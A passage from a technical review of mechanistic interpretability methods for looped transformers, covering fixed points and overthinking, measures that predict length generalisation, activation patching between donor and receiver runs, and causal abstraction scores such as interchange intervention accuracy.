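| Addition modulo 60, logarithmic schedule, length 32 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

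The first row matches the speed rule almost exactly. At one position per iteration, a network should solve 4/32 = 0.125 of the sequence after four iterations and half of it after 16. At length 64, twice the longest training length, the network still matches the rule up to 32 iterations, but after 48 it has solved 0.64 of the sequence instead of the expected 0.75.

In training, the third network ran for eight iterations on inputs of this length and answered 69% of positions correctly. Running it for sixteen iterations raised that to 97%, so it was still computing at eight. Because the inputs were not longer than those in training, the improvement came from letting the same computation finish.

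Beyond 16 iterations, its accuracy fell, so the correct answer evidently wasn't a stable fixed point for this network. The network for addition modulo 60 lost nearly all its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that their fixed-point argument does not cover such cases, so skip and similarity tests might still be informative. Because accuracy can fall on either side of the right number of iterations, they propose stopping after n/v iterations, rounded up, with v measured at the training lengths. On sequences of 48 rearrangements, this rule came close to the best result they found with any number of iterations.

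Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) named this decline overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They reduced it with a form of input injection and by training the network to continue from partial solutions after a random number of iterations. Their networks used convolutions, which pass information only between neighbouring positions, and were trained on 32-bit parity problems with at most 30 iterations. With about 200 iterations, they solved 97% of 512-bit problems. Successive states also became more alike. When the hidden state of a maze-solving network was erased at iteration 50, the network solved the maze again, so a fixed point of this kind depends on the problem and not on the sequence of states that led to it.

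Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a reason why input injection matters. Without it, the map G is the same for every input. He proves that such a network almost always has only isolated fixed points, so the weights alone determine the possible fixed points and the input can only affect which one the loop reaches. If G includes the input, each problem can have its own fixed points.

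Zhang and colleagues tested looped transformers on the same parity benchmark. When trained with n iterations on inputs of length n, two of four seeds still solved nearly every 128-bit problem, but all four failed at 256 bits. They suggest that attention lets distant positions interfere with a serial computation, and that convolutions prevent this.

Extra iterations can also distinguish problems that a network solves slowly from those it fails to solve. Krishna and colleagues ran their Sudoku networks for 512 iterations instead of the usual 16. The version with attention had solved 59.2% of 1,000 hard puzzles after 16 iterations and 87.5% by the end. It solved 283 of the 408 puzzles left unsolved at iteration 16, with a median solution time of 62 iterations. At iteration 16, one part of the hidden state was still changing by about 76% of its size per iteration on the puzzles the network would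 solve later, compared with 2.5% on those it had already solved. These changes shrank sharply once the network reached the correct grid.

On the puzzles the network never solved, the state kept changing until the end. But a state that stops changing can still be wrong. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a related puzzle-solving network, has several fixed points for a problem, some of which correspond to false solutions. That model tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches.

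Some loops settle so early that extra iterations add little. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), a recursive network answered 38.25% of a set of visual puzzles correctly after its first recursion and 40.50% at the end. Parts of one input may also settle at different times. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) found that half the tokens in a small looped language model had settled by iteration six, while about a tenth were still changing at iteration eight.

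### Which measurements predicted generalisation

If early iterations contain the algorithm, measurements of them should predict which seeds will handle longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with 16 seeds per task. They made all the measurements at lengths up to 32 and compared them with accuracy on longer sequences.

Two of the measurements are the speed of the solved prefix at length 32 and its completion, meaning how fully the network solves sequences of that length in the number of iterations it had in training. The rest are similarity tests, including a score that Anil and colleagues developed for path independence, the tendency to reach the same end state from any starting state. To compute the score, the experimenter runs the network on one input, starting from the final state it reached on another, and compares the result with the end state it usually reaches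 on the first input. Anil and colleagues found that this score strongly predicted accuracy on harder problems.

The table gives rank correlations between each measurement and the seeds' later accuracy. A value of 1 means that the seeds fall in the same order on both, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

| Measurement | 24 rearrangements, logarithmic schedule | 60 even rearrangements, n iterations | Running parity, n iterations |
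|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the solved prefix | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Cosine similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Jacobian similarity | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

A measurement of the solved prefix was the best predictor on every task. Speed was most useful with the logarithmic schedule, which allowed it to vary between seeds. With n iterations for length n, nearly all successful networks had the same speed.

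All three similarity tests did correlate strongly with failure on the 60 even rearrangements, however. Most seeds there either learned the whole task or never got past the second position, and a network that does little produces very similar states. Predicting failure from completion was also easy there, since this only required detecting whether a seed had learned the task at all. The results for parity and the 24 rearrangements are more informative, but with 16 seeds they are imprecise. For parity, the correlation of 0.58 has a rough 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8.

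The study's main text gives the test lengths as 64 and 128, but its appendix gives 32 and 64. If the appendix is right, completion at length 32 partly measures the same thing as the accuracy it is supposed to predict, so the correlations are too favourable.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoded output is not the computation itself. They therefore make claims about mechanisms only for networks where they also altered the hidden state at particular positions and iterations and found that the damage followed the solved prefix.

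Zhang and colleagues tested networks with at most about 25 million parameters on synthetic tasks, where the correct output at every position is known. Natural text provides no such outputs, and they did not apply τ to pretrained language models. Blayney and colleagues found that some pretrained language models also approach fixed points, so skip and similarity tests could mislead on these models too.

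## What happens when the hidden state is swapped between two runs?

Only an intervention can show that later iterations use a value in the hidden state. The usual intervention is activation patching, which copies part of the hidden state from one run into another and lets the second run finish. If the network follows a permutation from node to node, the second run should continue from the copied node.

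### The protocol

Patching needs two prompts. The receiver is the run whose answer the experimenter measures, and the donor is the run that supplies the copied state. The experimenter first runs the donor and records its hidden state g_t after every iteration t. The receiver then runs up to iteration t, reaching its own state h_t, and the experimenter overwrites a chosen set of positions P:

patched state at position p = g_t(p) if p is in P, and h_t(p) otherwise.

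The receiver then runs its remaining T − t iterations on the patched state and gives an answer.

The set P can't include every position. In a loop without input injection, only the hidden state passes from one iteration to the next. If the experimenter copies all of it, the receiver continues the donor's run and gives the donor's answer, whatever the network computes. The receiver has to keep the vectors of its own edge list, so the experimenter copies only the positions likely to hold the intermediate result.

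Experimenters usually measure how often the answer after the swap matches the donor's, the receiver's or the one the algorithm predicts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises adding a continuous measure, such as the difference between the output layer's scores for two candidate answers, because counts of correct answers can exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. The experimenter also needs to compare the results with those of the unpatched receiver, those of an untrained network put through the same procedure, and the rate expected by chance.

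The direction of the copy also matters. Suppose the network answers one prompt correctly, and the experimenter has altered another so that the network answers it wrongly. Copying the state from the intact run into the altered run tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the intact run needs its own state to get the answer right. The two tests can disagree if the network holds the same information in two places. How the experimenter alters the prompt also affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens with similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods push a model outside its normal range of behaviour.

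### Why the donor matters

Suppose the receiver's permutation π is the cycle 1→4→2→6→3→5→1 and the query is for four hops from node 1. The walk visits 4, 2 and 6 and ends at 3. Suppose also that the network makes one hop per iteration and the experimenter patches the state after the second hop.

One possible donor uses the same permutation but starts at node 2. Its path is 2, 6, 3, 5, 1, so after two hops it is at node 3. If the copied state holds the current node, the receiver continues from 3 to 5 and then to 1. If the donor had already computed its answer, the copied state holds 1, and the receiver also outputs 1.

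A donor with a different permutation separates these cases. Let ρ be the cycle 1→3→6→5→2→4→1, again with four hops from node 1, so the donor visits 3, 6 and 5 and ends at 2. After two hops the donor is at node 6. A receiver that continues the walk from there along its own edges goes to 3 and then to 5.

| Donor | Receiver continues the walk | Copied state held the donor's answer | Receiver ignores the patch |
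|---|---|---|---|
| Same permutation π, start at 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Different permutation ρ, start at 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The donor on ρ can also show how many hops the walk had completed when the state was copied. If it had completed one, the state holds node 3, and three more hops along π lead to 4. If it had completed three, the state holds node 5, and one more hop along π leads to 1. Each number of completed hops leads to a different answer, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume one hop per iteration.

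The answer 2 could come from a copied state that stores either the answer itself or the rest of the donor's route, 5 and then 2. Both possibilities contradict the claim that each iteration looks up the next edge in the prompt, but they describe different computations.

### Both tests on the permutation walk

Sesodia and colleagues ran both tests on their four-layer block, using six-hop queries and patching after each iteration in turn. They copied the vectors at two positions, the space before the answer and the answer's first digit. Copying only the vector at the space changed the first digit, but the second digit of a two-digit answer changed to the donor's in fewer than a tenth of cases. Each seed gave 2,000 answers, from 400 pairs of prompts with five queries each.

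| Seed | Shared permutation: share of donor's answers | Different permutations: highest share of the predicted node |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.00 from iteration 6 | 0.19 |
| 43 | 1.00 from iteration 2 | at most 0.06 |
| 44 | 1.00 from iteration 2 | at most 0.06 |
| 45 | 0.97 at iteration 2, at least 0.998 afterwards | at most 0.06 |
| 46 | 0.46 to 0.70 | at most 0.06 |

The main figure shows seeds 42 to 44. The donor's answer took over completely after iteration 2 in two of these seeds and after iteration 6 in the third. Seed 46 is hard to interpret because it answered only 76% of six-hop queries correctly without a patch. An untrained network gave neither the donor's answer nor the receiver's.

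The shared-permutation test shows that the network uses the copied vectors. In seeds 43 and 44, two positions held enough information after two iterations to determine the rest of the run. They probably didn't hold a finished answer, since probes on these seeds didn't find the answer until the end of iteration 5, even for a four-hop query.

In the second test, the donor had a different permutation but the same start node. Sesodia and colleagues calculated the node reached by following the donor's edges up to the patch and the receiver's edges afterwards. They scored only the 1,721 to 1,780 answers for which this node differed from both prompts' own answers. A network that follows one edge per iteration should give this node nearly every time. The node appeared more often than chance (1/16) in only one seed, where its rate reached 0.19 after iteration 5. The two-layer block did not exceed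 chance in any seed.

One explanation, raised earlier, is that the copied vectors held part of a planned route. Another is that the network does walk edge by edge but records its place in a form that fits only one prompt. For example, the state might store the next edge's position in the shuffled list. If a donor with the same permutation also had the same list, that position would still be correct. In a prompt with another permutation, a different edge would be at that position, and the network would continue from the wrong node.

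The scoring may also have missed some walks. The predicted node equals the donor's answer from iteration 6 on, which suggests that the calculation assumed one hop per iteration. But the four-layer block takes about two iterations for its first hop, at least on eight-hop queries. A network running one hop behind would give 4 instead of 5 in the small example and be scored as a failure. Comparing each answer with the node reached after every possible number of hops would reveal such a delay. Sesodia and colleagues also don't report how often the network gave the donor's answer in this test, which would help to identify a stored answer or route.

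The experiments show that the network uses the hidden state, but not that each iteration computes the next node from the current node and the prompt's edges.

### A swap that the receiver's next step acts on

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports the result that is mostly missing from the permutation walk. The task uses a knowledge graph, a set of entities linked by named relations. The query gives a starting entity and a list of relations, which the network has to follow in order. The links are not in the prompt, so the network has to store them in its weights during training.

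One of their two looped networks uses input injection and runs for a number of iterations that depends on input length. It keeps the current entity at a marker after the last relation. When they copied the vector at this marker from one run (the donor) into another (the receiver), the network applied the receiver's next relation to the donor's entity. When they instead replaced the vectors at the relations' positions, the network applied the substituted relation to the receiver's entity. Both effects occurred with high accuracy at hops beyond the training range.

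Here the donor run supplies the value and the receiving run supplies the operation, as in the swap between π and ρ. This result is good evidence that this network computes the next entity from the current one. The task may make such swaps easier, because an entity has the same outgoing links in every prompt, so the network can represent it the same way each time.

The other network sees the input only at the start and was trained with randomly chosen numbers of iterations. It spreads the walk across the sequence, holding the entity for hop k at the position of relation k. Liang and colleagues tested it on 64 queries of 14 hops, three more than the longest in training, using donors with a different starting entity but the same relations. After a patch at position 5, position 6 held the donor's entity in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer matched the donor's in 73.4%. A patch at position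 12 changed the entity at position 13 in 56.25% of cases. These donors resemble those with a shared permutation, so the final answer alone would not show whether the network continued the walk or used a stored result. The change at the next position is more direct evidence of an update.

### Maps of the damage

An experimenter can patch every position after every iteration and record which outputs go wrong, instead of looking for one predicted answer. Zhang and colleagues did this for their networks that compute running products. They changed the vector at one position, let the loop finish and counted the errors.

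In both networks that Zhang and colleagues mapped, none of the 72 combinations of position and iteration damaged an output to the left of the patch. This is informative only if positions can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, because otherwise damage could not spread leftward. They describe the attention as global.

Errors spread to the right only into positions that the solved prefix had not yet reached. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the speed that Zhang and colleagues had measured from the decoded outputs. The decoded prefix therefore matches a boundary in the computation, and the speed isn't just a product of the output layer.

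The patch was also split by the parts of the two-layer block. The first layer's attention carried almost all the damage between positions, about ten times as much as the second layer's attention. The amount for the feed-forward parts was between those two.

The maps showed two kinds of network. When Zhang and colleagues changed the stored value at a position a network had already solved, some networks permanently gave a wrong output there, and one restored the correct value within one iteration.

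| Network | Average damage at the changed position |
|---|---|
| 60 even rearrangements of five objects, n iterations | 0.02 |
| 24 rearrangements of four objects, logarithmic schedule | 0.95 |
| 24 rearrangements of four objects, n/2 iterations | 0.96 |
| 120 rearrangements of five objects, pairs first | 0.99 |

They confirmed the split with a larger swap. After iteration 16, they replaced the states of the solved prefix in one run with those from a run on a different input. The network for 24 rearrangements kept the other run's values at 97% to 100% of these positions. The network for the 60 even rearrangements kept them at 2% and returned to the correct values for its own input at 99%.

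A network that repairs a swapped value may keep applying its rule at positions it has already solved, which restores the value from the intact input. If an experimenter measures only the final output, this repair would look like evidence that the network ignores the state. The maps prevent this mistake because they include positions and iterations where the value still matters.

### Edge swaps at chosen depths

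In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) designed donors that differ from the receiver by only two edges. They studied models with latent thoughts, like those of Aswal and colleagues. They note that they did not include looped transformers, so their results apply to loops only by analogy.

Each problem gives shuffled premises of the form "A is B", which are the edges of a graph, and asks which one of two candidate nodes can be reached from a root node. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems of three to six hops. One version answered directly, one first wrote out a proof, and one had six pause tokens. The other two computed six latent thoughts without any training on intermediate results. While answering, the full-latent model could also attend to the prompt, but the bottleneck model could attend only to its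 six thoughts.

Most versions did well within the training range. On problems of seven to twelve hops, the two latent models were the most accurate and the model with written proofs was the worst. Cheng and Zhang traced part of the difference to shortcuts. They built pairs of problems that had the same answer and path but different numbers of edges at particular nodes. The direct and pause-token models depended heavily on how many edges led into each candidate, and the model with written proofs depended on the edges at the root's immediate successors. The latent models were affected much less in both tests.

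To look for signs of search inside the models, Cheng and Zhang used representational similarity analysis, which needs no trained decoder. Let F_d be the set of nodes reachable from the root by a path of exactly d edges. For every pair of problems, they measured how much the two sets F_d differ and how much the model's vectors at thought t differ. A high rank correlation between these differences means that problems with similar sets also have similar vectors. If the model searches outward from the root, the correlation should peak at later thoughts as d increases.

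They summarise this movement in a score called diagonality. For each depth d, they rank the thoughts by their correlation and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. They then add up the ranks over all depths in three ways: S_static uses the best single thought for every depth, S_top uses the best thought for each depth separately, and S_fwd uses the best sequence of thoughts that never moves backward. The score is

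diagonality = (S_fwd − S_static) / (S_top − S_static).

Suppose there are three depths and three thoughts, and thought 2 always has a rank of at least 0.5. If thoughts 1, 2 and 3 are the best at depths 1, 2 and 3 respectively, then S_top and S_fwd are both 3, S_static is 2, and the score is 1. If the best thoughts are in reverse order, moving forward has no advantage over staying at thought 2, and the score is 0.

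The bottleneck model had the highest and most consistent diagonality, followed by the full-latent model. The direct and pause-token models had almost none. The same analysis for a search backward from the candidates found no consistent pattern in any model. However, diagonality uses only ranks, so weak correlations in the right order can also produce a high score. Correlations also can't show that the model uses what it represents.

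Suppose the solution is r→a→b→c→A and a separate chain is s→p→q→u→B. Swapping the edges at depth 3 replaces b→c and q→u with b→u and q→c. The root r now leads to B instead of A, but the node names, the order of the premises and the number of edges at every node stay the same. Cheng and Zhang ran the model on both versions, copied thought t from the altered run into the original run, recomputed the later thoughts and checked whether the answer changed from A to B.

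If the search proceeds from the root, this copy should have no effect until the search has passed the altered edge. After two hops, both runs are at b. After three, the original is at c and the donor is at u, and the receiver's own premise u→B leads the search to the donor's answer. The deeper the altered edge, the later the copy should start to work, so the successful copies should fill a triangle in a grid of thoughts against depths.

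The triangle appeared clearly in the bottleneck model, less clearly in the full-latent model and not at all in the pause-token model. It also helps settle whether an early thought already contains the finished answer, which the shared-permutation donor leaves open. An early thought that responds to shallow swaps but not deep ones can't contain the finished answer, because it also depends on the deep edges. The later thoughts must therefore combine the copied result with the rest of the receiver's graph.

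Six thoughts are enough for problems of up to twelve hops, so the thoughts don't correspond to single hops. Cheng and Zhang call the process a "soft" loop. They also ran the models with five and seven thoughts. The bottleneck model kept its accuracy both times, the full-latent model lost accuracy with five, and the pause-token model lost accuracy with seven.

### An eight-component circuit

Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the bottleneck model that carry out the search. Its four layers contain 20 components, of which 16 are attention heads (separate attention units) and four are feed-forward networks. They removed components one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average. At every stage, the reduced model had to agree with the full model on at least 90% of answers and predict the full model's margin between the two candidates with an R² of at least 0.8. Eight components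 remained, with 91.9% agreement and an R² of 0.837.

On new problems of seven to twelve hops, these eight components matched the full model's answers 90.9% of the time. Keeping only the other twelve gave 52.7%, and keeping eight random components gave 55.8%. Both figures are close to chance, since every question has two candidates.

The circuit also preserved the effect of the swaps. On eight-hop problems with edges swapped at depth 4, copying a thought raised the share of donor answers by up to 69.9 percentage points in the full model and 63.9 in the circuit. A patch that only confused the model would make it give the donor's candidate about half the time, which is too low to explain either increase.

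One attention head in the last layer looks up the edges. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies a mixture of the value vectors from the positions that match well. For a premise "A is B", changing A affected the answer mainly through the keys, and changing B affected it mainly through the values. So this head apparently finds the premises that begin with a currently reachable node and retrieves the nodes they lead to.

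The last layer's feed-forward network helps turn this information into the next thought. When Cheng and Zhang changed the head's result, the next query moved toward the donor's even with the feed-forward output held fixed, and it moved further when they recomputed that output. The vector that bypasses the network therefore carries part of the update.

Three heads in the last layer, including the one that looks up edges, compare the current thought with the two candidates. Cheng and Zhang replaced the query with one from a search that began at the other chain's root, and separately replaced the candidates' keys with keys from a graph in which the candidates were swapped. Either replacement alone lowered the correct candidate's score relative to the other's. Making both restored it, as expected if the answer depends on the query matching the key.

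This gives a more complete account of an update than a successful swap alone, but it covers one kind of small model on one synthetic task. The pruning thresholds also allow for computation outside the eight components, since about one answer in eleven differs from the full model's.

### Every position and every iteration

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used patching to find where a looped transformer retrieves facts stored in its weights. Their simplest queries have an entity and two relations, so the network must find an intermediate entity before the answer. They corrupted the first entity and relation, restored the original vector at the first relation's position at one depth, and measured how much the answer recovered.

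For combinations of facts seen in training, an ordinary eight-layer transformer represented the intermediate entity around layer 5, and restoring the vector there helped it recover the answer. For facts it had never combined in training, the intermediate entity became readable only from layer 7, too late to look up the second fact. When a four-layer block was run twice, restoring the vector at any layer of the first iteration affected the answer. The second iteration could then use the same weights, and the same stored facts, to apply the second relation.

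Kohli and colleagues also used patching to explain a misleadingly good result. In an early version of the task, networks trained on chains of up to 40 relations performed well on chains of 80. The researchers ran a 60-relation query and replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from another 60-relation query, covering every position and every layer of every iteration. The answer's score changed most when they replaced vectors in a short stretch at the end of the list of relations, because the network was largely guessing the answer from the last few relations.

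Such guessing works when several entities lead to the same entity under a relation. Each hop then leaves fewer entities where the walk could be, until the last relations almost determine the answer. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the task so that each relation is a permutation of all 200 entities, which keeps every entity possible after every hop. A probe for the final answer would not have revealed the problem, because the network did represent that answer.

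### States that don't fit the receiver

A state from the donor run can contain the right variable and still fail in the receiving run. Liang and colleagues found an example in the network that keeps its current entity at a fixed marker. They replaced the vector at a relation's position, just before the network uses the relation, with the vector from the same position two iterations later. The network then skipped the relation, although the relation itself had not changed.

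The average difference between the two vectors defines a direction that apparently marks whether a relation is ready for use. Liang and colleagues estimated this direction from earlier positions and tested it on relation 14 of longer inputs. With the later vector patched in, the network made the correct hop in 9.4% of cases. Adding the direction raised this to 93.8%, the same as without a patch, while adding a random direction of equal length left it at 9.4%. Without knowing about this direction, an experimenter who took the donor's state from the wrong iteration might have concluded that the position does not encode the relation.

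More generally, a patched state may combine features that never occur together in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move a network's states outside their natural range. Some of these shifts don't affect the conclusion, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that interactions between the patch and the rest of the state grow with the distance between the two runs. This is a reason to choose donors that differ from the receiver as little as possible, such as the graphs of Cheng and Zhang.

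### Patching only part of a vector

A smaller patch interferes less with the receiver, but the experimenter has to choose the right part of the vector to replace. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a network released by Kohli and colleagues to find the part of a vector that encodes the current entity. They replaced only this part, at a single position, in ten-hop queries. The donor started from another entity but shared the receiver's remaining relations. The patch changed the following entities within one more iteration and also changed the final answer.

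The experiment had two controls for damage from the swap. One replaced random parts of the vector, and the other used donors that had reached the receiver's own entity through different relations. With these donors, the network kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time, so the replaced part seems to carry little about the earlier route. This control can't rule out that the state already stores the answer, because a donor with the same entity and the same remaining relations also has the same answer. The changes in the intermediate entities are better evidence that the network continues the walk.

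A partial patch can also succeed by activating a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one number in a vector is 0 in the receiver and 2 in the donor, but later layers ignore it. A second number is 0 in every normal run, but later layers would respond if it changed. If the experimenter copies the donor's value only along the diagonal direction between the two, the receiver's pair changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The answer may now change because the second number is 1. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes work that demonstrated such dormant paths and later work that disputed how often they occur. Replacing the whole vector at that position avoids this error, since the pair would become (2, 0) and the answer would stay the same.

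### Backup paths

A patch can also fail to change the answer because another part of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model caused another layer to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing how much a part adds directly to the correct answer's score with how much the score falls when that part is removed. If an attention head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up about 0.3.

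The term "repair" may suggest too much. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the compensating heads already work against the removed part in the intact model. Once that part is gone, they have nothing to counteract, so the damage looks smaller than expected. Under either explanation, a small change in the answer is weak evidence that the network does not use the patched value.

In a looped network, the next iteration may also recompute the original value from the prompt, because it applies the same weights again. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found signs of this in looped language models, where later iterations partly restored the original answer after a patch in an earlier one. An experimenter can check for this by reading the patched position again after the next iteration. If the donor's value is gone, repeating the patch in every later iteration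 would test whether the network uses the value whenever it is present, though it would also block any normal update at that position.

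## How well can the algorithm's trace predict the effect of interventions?

Swapping internal states between two runs can change the network's answer for reasons that don't fit the algorithm. In the causal abstraction framework of Geiger and colleagues, the experimenter makes corresponding swaps in the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs agree. If the algorithm explains the network, it should predict the result of every such swap.

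Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm gives 6. If the experimenter replaces the algorithm's partial sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), it gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 12 on (1, 2, 3) when the experimenter copies in the vector at that location from its run on (4, 5, 6). An answer of 15 would suggest that the location already held the whole sum, and an answer of 9 that it held only x.

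Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. They chose 1,000 examples, which gives a million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap had the effect predicted by a simple logical algorithm. For most of the algorithm's variables, these sets were sizeable in BERT and much smaller in a weaker recurrent network. Probes for the relation between two noun phrases succeeded at nearly every location they tried, even after subtracting a control, but the swaps worked at only a few locations.

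### Counting the matches

The network and the algorithm rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of donor-receiver pairs for which the two give the same output after the same swap.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network must compute the logical AND of two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false. It computes two hidden numbers and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.

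| Input | First number, 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ | Second number, 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

The network is right on every input. The hypothesis is that its first number stands for x₁ and its second for x₂. Suppose we copy the first number from the donor input, "true, false", into the receiver input, "false, true". The algorithm now has two true values and outputs "true", but the network has 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and outputs "false".

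Each variable has 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and each pair gives one swap. The algorithm gives "true" after four of these swaps, but the network does so after only one. Two of the other three bring the sum to exactly 1, which does not exceed the threshold. The network's output therefore differs from the algorithm's on three swaps per variable, or six of 32, and the accuracy is 26/32 = 81.25%.

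That result is less impressive when compared with simple baselines. If the swaps had no effect, the network would still match the algorithm in 24 of the 32 cases, or 75%, because those swaps should not change the answer. A network that always answered "false" would also score 75%. The informative cases are the eight swaps that should change the output, which Geiger and colleagues called impactful in their work on BERT. The network gets four of these right, all cases in which "true" should become "false", and always answering "false" would get the same four right.

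Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network on the outcome of one swap. After a single weight update, its accuracy on swaps was 100%. Its answers on all four ordinary inputs did not change, so only an intervention can distinguish the two versions of the network.

### From one swap to a loop

The experimenter can patch a looped network after any iteration, and has to decide which step of the algorithm that iteration corresponds to. The score can be extended to a grid, where the entry for iteration t and step k is the share of pairs in which the network patched after iteration t gives the same answer as the algorithm with its variable swapped after step k. The entries should be high where k = t if the network walks one hop per iteration, and where k = 2t if it walks two.

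As with probes, the experimenter has to fix the schedule in advance or report the whole grid. On a cycle of 16 nodes, a random guess matches one predicted node with probability 1/16, but accepting the node predicted by any of six steps raises that probability to as much as 6/16.

Every score has to be reported with its no-effect baseline, because the baseline varies between tasks. In the walk, a permutation never sends two different nodes to the same node, so a swap should change the answer unless the donor and the receiver are at the same node. With random donors on 16 nodes, the baseline is 1/16. In running parity, the donor and the receiver have the same value half the time, so the baseline is 1/2.

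A second baseline is the share of pairs in which the algorithm's prediction equals the donor's own answer. For donors that share the receiver's permutation and have the same number of hops left, this share is 100%. A separate score for the impactful pairs also helps, alongside the usual results for an untrained network and for unpatched runs.

### Lowering one estimate in Bellman-Ford

The shortest-path example shows how an edit can separate two algorithms that no probe can. The graph has edges A→B of length 4, A→C of length 1, C→B of length 2, B→D of length 1 and C→D of length 5. The usual rule keeps a node's old estimate if it is smaller than anything its neighbours offer. A variant forgets the old estimate and recomputes it from the neighbours alone, with the source fixed at 0:

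new d(v) = smallest d(u) + w(u,v).

After k steps on a graph with no negative edge lengths, both rules give every node the length of the shortest route with at most k edges. Their traces on these graphs are therefore identical, so even a probe that perfectly recovers every estimate at every step can't show which rule the network uses.

Now suppose the experimenter lowers B's estimate from 4 to 2 after the first step. The table lists the estimates for A, B, C and D.

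| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate kept if smaller | (0, 2, 1, ∞) | (0, 2, 1, 3) | (0, 2, 1, 3) |
| Estimate recomputed from neighbours | (0, 2, 1, ∞) | (0, 3, 1, 3) | (0, 3, 1, 4) |
| Edit has no effect | (0, 4, 1, ∞) | (0, 3, 1, 5) | (0, 3, 1, 4) |

Under the first rule, B keeps the false value 2, and D ends at 3. Under the second, B returns to 3 at the next step, and D is corrected one step later. The final distances then match those of the unedited run, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the network had not used the edited value. D's estimate after step 2 shows whether it did, since the estimate is 3 if the network used the edited value and 5 if it did not.

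The choice of value matters too. If the experimenter raises B from 4 to 7, both rules give (0, 3, 1, 6) and then (0, 3, 1, 4). Only a value below B's true distance leaves a lasting difference. Ordinary runs on this graph never produce such a value, so it has to come from a donor run on another graph.

It is safer to make the donor by shortening A→C to 0 than by setting A→B to 2, because B's vector may also contain the length of A→B. If it does, copying the whole vector would also copy the false length, and a network that recomputes B's distance would keep arriving at 2, as if it followed the first rule. Shortening A→C leaves B's own incoming edges unchanged, and B still reaches 2 through C at step 2. If the experimenter copies B's vector from the donor run after step 2 into the original run at the same point, the first rule again ends at (0, 2, 1, 3) and the second at (0, 3, 1, 4).

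### Learning where a variable is stored

All this assumes that the experimenter knows which part of B's vector holds the estimate. In the AND network each variable had its own number, but a trained network may spread a variable over many numbers and store several variables in the same numbers.

Distributed alignment search learns the variable's location from swaps. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the method, the experimenter first chooses the number of directions, m, that the variable may occupy. An orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, converts the donor's and receiver's vectors to new coordinates. The experimenter replaces the receiver's first m coordinates with the donor's, converts the result back with the inverse of W and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts W, but not the network, to make the outputs after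 the swaps match the algorithm's. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used to train W.

For a single direction v of length 1, the whole operation is

h_new = h_receiver + (v·h_donor − v·h_receiver) v.

This search can find a variable that no swap of individual numbers would isolate. But it trains the map on the algorithm's answers, so the map might do some of the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

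The risk grows with the flexibility of the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task, provided that different inputs always give different hidden states and every layer can still produce every output. The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the paper also tested whether training finds one.

One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With orthogonal maps, the algorithm that first checks each pair became much harder to align in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggests where the network does this computation. With non-linear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in every layer, and it still scored over 80% when the network had random weights.

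The paper also followed a language model with 410 million parameters through training. The model had to name the person who receives something in a short story about two people, and it began to learn this around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map aligned the hypothesised algorithm with the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. The non-linear map failed on stories with names it had not been trained on, so it had apparently learned facts about particular names.

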